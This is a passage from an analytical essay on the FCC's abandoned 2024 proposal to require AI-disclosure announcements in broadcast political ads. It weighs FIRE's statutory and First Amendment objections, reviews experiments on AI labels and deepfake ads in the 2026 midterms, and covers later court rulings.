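But it lets other agencies use only the powers they already have. The Postal Service was enforcing a statute against false representations in the mail, and the FCC had no equivalent statute for political ads. The Center's argument therefore defeats the claim that the FEC's role excludes the FCC, but it doesn't show that the FCC had authority of its own. FIRE quoted Simington's broader objection that "authority to accomplish this regulation doesn't exist."

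FIRE also notes that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* did not give the FCC a role in AI policy. This adds little to its argument, because an executive branch policy paper cannot change the powers Congress gave the FCC by statute.

Axios (2024) reported that the FEC and FCC were still arguing over jurisdiction in August. On the day FIRE filed, the FEC declined to make a rule, which ended the practical worry about overlapping rules but did not give the FCC any new power.

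### What Congress did, and what became of the proposal

FIRE thought Congress was better placed to act because a statute would settle the question of authority and legislators could weigh the constitutional problems first. It cited three Senate bills: the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the AI Transparency in Elections Act and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act. None became law before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

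The FCC could not require AI disclosures on every platform, but the transparency bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski would have, according to The Desk's *FCC chair proposes AI disclosure rule for political ads on TV, radio* (2024). FIRE's preference for Congress did not mean it endorsed such bills, as its joint letter against two AI bills shows.

Congress did not forbid the FCC's rule. Republicans introduced the Ending FCC Meddling In Our Elections Act, and Law360's *GOP Senate Bill To Bar FCC's AI Disclosure Rule Blocked* reported that a legislative effort to stop the rule had failed in the Senate.

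The FCC never adopted the rule. Carr, who had called the proposal unlawful, became chairman in January 2025, and it had little chance after that. Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads*, written during the 2026 campaign, confirms that the FCC, the FEC and Congress produced no national rules. Most states now have their own rules, which differ widely.

The formal status of the docket is less certain, although a proposed rule is not binding whether or not its docket is open. No order specifically withdrawing the proposal has come to light. Radio Ink's *FCC Ends 2,000 Dormant Dockets, Keeps Radio Reforms in Play* reported that the agency closed 2,048 inactive proceedings in December 2025, which may have included this one. In August 2026 the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) listed a proceeding on AI robocalls but not the political ad proposal.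 The omission suggests but does not prove that the FCC had dropped the plan, because the published list covers only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses.

Carr has at times seemed to take a broader view of the FCC's powers since his 2024 dissent. In that dissent, he warned that the Democrats' theory would make the agency "the nation's speech police" because it rested on a decades-old policy that stations should keep false material off the air. In December 2025, he announced that the FCC would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). That proceeding concerns the models rather than political ads, but it too would need authority from Congress. In October 2026, after Wedgewood Polls said it had fabricated election polls, Carr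 criticised broadcasters for airing them without regard to "basic journalistic ethics" (Rowe, 2026, *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*).

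## Whether a compulsory AI disclosure is compatible with the First Amendment

Even if Congress had given the FCC the power to require AI announcements, the rule would have had to satisfy the First Amendment. The difficulty would depend on which test a court applied. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few rules about speech survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the rule must directly advance a real and substantial interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Under exacting scrutiny, which courts apply to disclosure rules in election law, the disclosure must be substantially related to a sufficiently important interest.

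### Which test applies

FIRE argued for strict scrutiny, which content-based laws normally face. It relied first on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic. The FCC thought its announcement was neutral, but its proposal would have required the announcement for a candidate's ad with an AI-generated street scene and not for a car dealer's. That is a distinction by topic, so FIRE seems right on this point.

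FIRE also objected that the rule compels speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The Court saw no constitutional difference between compelled facts and compelled opinions, which weakens the FCC's defense that it would "merely require a factual statement". But *Riley* allows more than FIRE's use of it suggests. The Court said in a footnote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals, so some short factual disclosures are acceptable.

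Courts more readily uphold required factual disclosures in commercial advertising. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to add uncontroversial facts to an ad if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. FIRE cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court decision, to show that this standard does not apply to political speech.

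The FCC expected a more lenient test, partly because of *Ruggiero v. FCC* (2003), from which it took a standard it called "heightened rational basis". FIRE seems to have fully answered this argument by pointing out that the court in *Ruggiero* had upheld a ban on low-power radio licences for former pirate broadcasters, a rule about applicants' past conduct and not about anything said on air.

*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) is a more serious obstacle for FIRE. The Supreme Court upheld rules that made stations offer airtime to people attacked on their programmes, reasoning that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. FIRE replied that the decision rested on the technology of 1969, that the FCC itself had rejected the scarcity argument in 1985, and that the D.C. Circuit had ordered the repeal of the personal attack rules in 2000. These points make *Red Lion* vulnerable,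 but it still bound lower courts in 2024, and a judge reviewing the FCC's rule would probably have applied intermediate scrutiny to broadcasters. Broadcast rules can fail that test. The Supreme Court used it in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) to strike down a ban on editorials by publicly funded stations. This broadcast standard does not extend to cable, so the same announcement might have faced intermediate scrutiny on a local station and strict scrutiny on a cable channel.

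Supporters of the rule relied most on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a requirement that televised election ads name who is responsible for them. Public Citizen's *FCC Proposal on AI-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* stressed the Court's reasoning that such disclaimers inform voters and prevent nobody from speaking. FIRE answered that those disclosure requirements applied to participants in politics, not to the media that carry their messages. It may matter more that the disclaimers tell viewers who is speaking, not how the ad was made, a difference that also weakened the FCC's reliance on § 317. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court also tightened exacting scrutiny by requiring narrow tailoring.

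The choice of test matters less than the long argument over it suggests, because under every plausible test for political speech except the standard taken from *Ruggiero*, a court would examine how well the rule fits its purpose.

### FIRE's case under intermediate scrutiny

FIRE claimed that the rule would fail even under intermediate scrutiny, and its first argument concerned the harm. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court said that the government must show that the harms it describes are real and that its rule will materially reduce them. The FCC's notice devoted two paragraphs to AI in political ads and referred only to a "potential" for deception. Public Citizen cited more evidence, including the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and a fake recording of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, that seemed to condone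 police brutality. These incidents were real, but Public Citizen's American examples spread by telephone or online, where the FCC's rule would not have applied.

FIRE also objected that a broadcast-only rule would miss most of the problem. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked a Maryland law that made websites publish and keep records about the political ads they carried. Maryland had wanted to counter Russian interference, but the court noted that Russia had worked mainly through unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. FIRE thought the FCC's rule had the same defect. But as Public Citizen noted, the Court in *Citizens United* rejected the argument that a disclaimer rule was invalid because it covered broadcast ads and not other media. FIRE did not address that passage. Leaving out the internet weakens the FCC's case, but that alone is probably not enough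 to invalidate the rule.

*McManus* more strongly supports the objection that the duty would fall on stations. The court thought it mattered that Maryland had burdened platforms when it could have regulated ad buyers. FIRE drew the same contrast between speakers and messengers and suggested that a duty on speakers would also work better. The comparison is imperfect because the court distinguished websites from broadcasters, as FIRE acknowledged in a footnote, and stations already announce who paid for political ads. Still, a station may not know whether an ad contains AI content, while the advertiser does.

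The dispute about counterspeech, or answering bad speech with more speech, is harder to settle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors, partly because other people could expose the lie. FIRE said the press would be eager to report deceptive AI ads, and that the FCC had to show such exposure would not work. Public Citizen repeated its point that a denial is weak against a convincing recording, and cited *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), about a television ad for shaving cream. The ad seemed to show the cream softening sandpaper but used plexiglass covered in sand, and the Court agreed that it had deceived viewers who thought they were seeing proof.

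The analogy works well for a fabricated speech, though the case concerned commercial advertising. FIRE also objected that the FCC had not explained why an administrative process would handle deception better than the press. Here FIRE overlooks the main advantage of a label, which is that viewers see it with the ad and need not wait for anyone to investigate. But the label depends on the advertiser's honesty, and a campaign willing to invent an opponent's confession may also be willing to tell the station that the ad contains no AI.

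#### Complaints as a campaign tactic

If stations or the FCC acted on complaints about undisclosed AI, campaigns would have a reason to file complaints against each other. FIRE compared this with an Ohio law against false political statements, which let anyone complain to a state commission. In 2010 Representative Steve Driehaus filed a complaint under it against the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group that planned to accuse him on billboards of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The Supreme Court held in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) that the group could challenge the law, noting that complaints could force a speaker to spend time and money on lawyers in the last days before an election. An appeals court struck the law down in 2016.

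The question under the FCC's rule would have been easier to answer than the one under Ohio's. An ad's maker can normally say whether software generated a piece of footage, which is a matter of fact, while the meaning of a vote on a health care bill is a matter of political argument. But a complaint can harm a campaign before anyone answers it, and small campaigns are the least able to handle the distraction.

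### One label for three kinds of AI

FIRE gave the example of an ad with AI-generated footage of a rolling cornfield. The FCC's proposed definition did not depend on deception, so that ad would have carried the same announcement as one in which a candidate who speaks only English uses a cloned voice to deliver a real speech in Spanish, or one in which an AI-generated opponent confesses to taking bribes. Viewers could not have told from the announcement which ad contained a lie.

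FIRE called a compulsory AI disclosure a "scarlet letter" and predicted that viewers would come to treat every labeled ad as false. Fergusson (2024) raised a similar worry in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, written for a privacy group that wanted the FCC to go further and restrict the most harmful AI content. He warned that advertisers could exploit a vague announcement. Pairing a true statement with AI-generated content could make viewers doubt the statement. Including some obviously artificial content could make viewers trust a subtler fake beside it, because they would think they had already found the AI.

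Both groups proposed fixes. Public Citizen wanted the definition to cover only content that AI had "completely or primarily generated or significantly edited". It cited Meta, which had labeled modestly retouched photographs "Made with AI" and changed its policy after users complained. The narrower definition would exempt a campaign that uses AI to sharpen real footage from the label. The three ads would probably still carry it. The cornfield is entirely generated, and the translated candidate is, in a literal sense, saying something the candidate never said.

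Fergusson preferred to change the wording so that stations would announce, for example, that an ad contains AI-generated "audiovisual depictions of a political candidate". That would distinguish the cornfield ad from the other two, but the honest translation and the invented confession would still carry the same label.

To do that, a rule would have to depend on whether the ad misrepresents what someone said or did. Many states have taken roughly this approach. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political ads by June 2026, and the most common kind requires a disclaimer on deepfakes. Such a rule fits its purpose much better than the FCC's, but somebody has to decide which ads are deceptive, which raises some of the same problems as Ohio's law. The FCC avoided that judgment by proposing a label for every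 political ad with AI-generated content. FIRE is consistent in objecting to both approaches, but changing a rule to meet one objection will tend to make it more vulnerable to the other.

### What experiments on labels have found

FIRE told the FCC that viewers would read the label as an admission of dishonesty, citing a poll that showed Americans worried about deepfakes. Better evidence appeared a few weeks later. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates, with or without an AI disclaimer, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The disclaimers lowered people's opinion of the candidate behind the ad. In attack ads, viewers rated the target as more trustworthy and appealing than the attacker, according to one of the researchers, quoted in Slashdot's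 *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* (2024).

The penalty applied to harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive ones, as FIRE had predicted. This suggests that the label burdens speakers even though it stops nobody from speaking. As many as 37 percent of participants did not remember seeing any AI disclaimer, so many viewers may gain nothing from one. Yet participants from both parties preferred labels on every use of AI, even innocuous ones. A court would not treat that preference as a justification for compelling speech, but it counts against the idea that viewers find broad labels useless. Because the study used fictional candidates, it could not show how much a label matters to voters who already support someone.

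Other experiments tested labels on online content rather than campaign ads. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two survey experiments with more than 7,500 Americans. They compared labels about how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in the content's claims, which supports Public Citizen's view that even a plain AI label can protect people from a fake. All the material was misleading, though, so the experiments could not measure how much labels harm honest content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a random sample of the population. An AI label made people think the content was less accurate but had limited other effects.

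AI labels may do little to make messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Older people were the exception and reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. These results probably apply better to honest AI-written ads than to deepfakes, because the merits of a policy argument don't depend on who wrote it, but the effect of a fake confession depends on viewers thinking it happened.

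Disclosure may not fully counter the effect of a deepfake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says viewers who know a clip is synthetic may still come away with bad feelings about the person in it.

Together, the experiments provide stronger support for FIRE's claim that labels harm honest advertisers than for its claim that labels do not help viewers.

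### Deepfake ads in 2024 and 2026

FIRE's description of the harm as conjectural held up well in 2024. According to PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized part in that year's election misinformation, and people who wanted to mislead voters mostly used older methods such as misrepresented or staged images. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agreed that the predicted catastrophe had not happened, but thought the data too poor for definitive conclusions, partly because political ads disclose so little.

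In 2026 campaigns used AI openly and on television. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI ads by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by September, with just under $80 million spent on them across broadcast television, streaming and other digital outlets. By mid-October spending had reached $137 million, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). That is a little over one percent of all campaign advertising spending, which Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) puts at more than $10 billion.

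Wesleyan Media Project found no AI disclaimer on 69 percent of these ads. The true share is probably higher, because the group found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. Disclosure was even rarer in campaigns' own channels. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors on websites, emails and X posts from 2023 to 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 candidates. The detectors flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images. The researchers checked 505 of the X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure on any of them. Detectors make mistakes, so some of those images may have been real, but it is very unlikely that all of them were.

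The same study bears on FIRE's argument that AI helps campaigns with little money. Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose AI-use scores were about 20 percent lower. But better-funded campaigns used slightly more than poorly funded ones, which does not suggest that AI has mainly been a tool for campaigns with little money. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found no overall difference in AI use between candidates subject to a state AI law and those who were not, although federal candidates under such laws used modestly less. This is weak evidence against a large chilling effect because most of these laws target only deceptive content.

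In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign released a video in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, rewrites the Book of Genesis. Talarico had made the quoted remarks before, but the scene was invented. Dale Leal reports that a notice about AI did not appear until 20 seconds in. The FCC's proposed rule would have allowed on-screen text during an ad, so a notice this late might have complied. To prevent this, Public Citizen had asked for the disclosure to come at the start.

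Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. He won, but that does not show that the ads had no effect, because a candidate can lose votes to an ad and still win, and Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, had a bad year generally. Nobody seems to have isolated the ads' effect on the vote.

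If the FCC proposed its rule today, it could easily show that campaigns air realistic fakes of their opponents, usually without disclosing it, but it still could not show that the fakes change election results. A court might not require that evidence, since the FCC's stated interest was in informing viewers, and a viewer can be deceived without changing their vote. FIRE's objection that the FCC relied on conjecture is therefore weaker than when FIRE filed it, while its objection to labeling harmless content has, if anything, gained support.

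### Later rulings

A California case gave FIRE's general approach some early support. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which prohibited materially deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a deepfake parody of a Kamala Harris ad, sued. FIRE noted in its explainer that a federal court blocked the law two weeks later. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny and thought counterspeech and existing law were less restrictive remedies. He also objected to the required label, which would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez issued a final ruling that the law violated the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law on online platforms, but he did so under a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, so that decision does not help answer the constitutional question.

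AB 2839 was mainly a ban, while the FCC proposed only a disclosure, so FIRE cannot apply the result directly to the FCC's proposal. The October 2024 order left one disclosure requirement in force, for audio-only content. A short spoken notice on a radio ad looks more like that requirement than like the label that would have covered Kohls's video.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is less helpful to FIRE. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. Although the law depends on content, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from minors and the law burdened adults only incidentally. This reasoning does not easily extend to an AI label, because political ads have full constitutional protection for every audience. FIRE had cited an earlier appeals court ruling in the same case, which had blocked a separate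 requirement that the sites display health warnings. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling, so it survived.

The decision matters more for FIRE's claim that the FCC's rule would fail intermediate scrutiny. The challengers complained that Texas's law left out search engines and social media, where minors can find the same material, but the Court did not think this omission invalidated the law. Together with *Citizens United*, the decision makes it harder to argue that a disclosure rule is invalid merely because it covers only television and radio.
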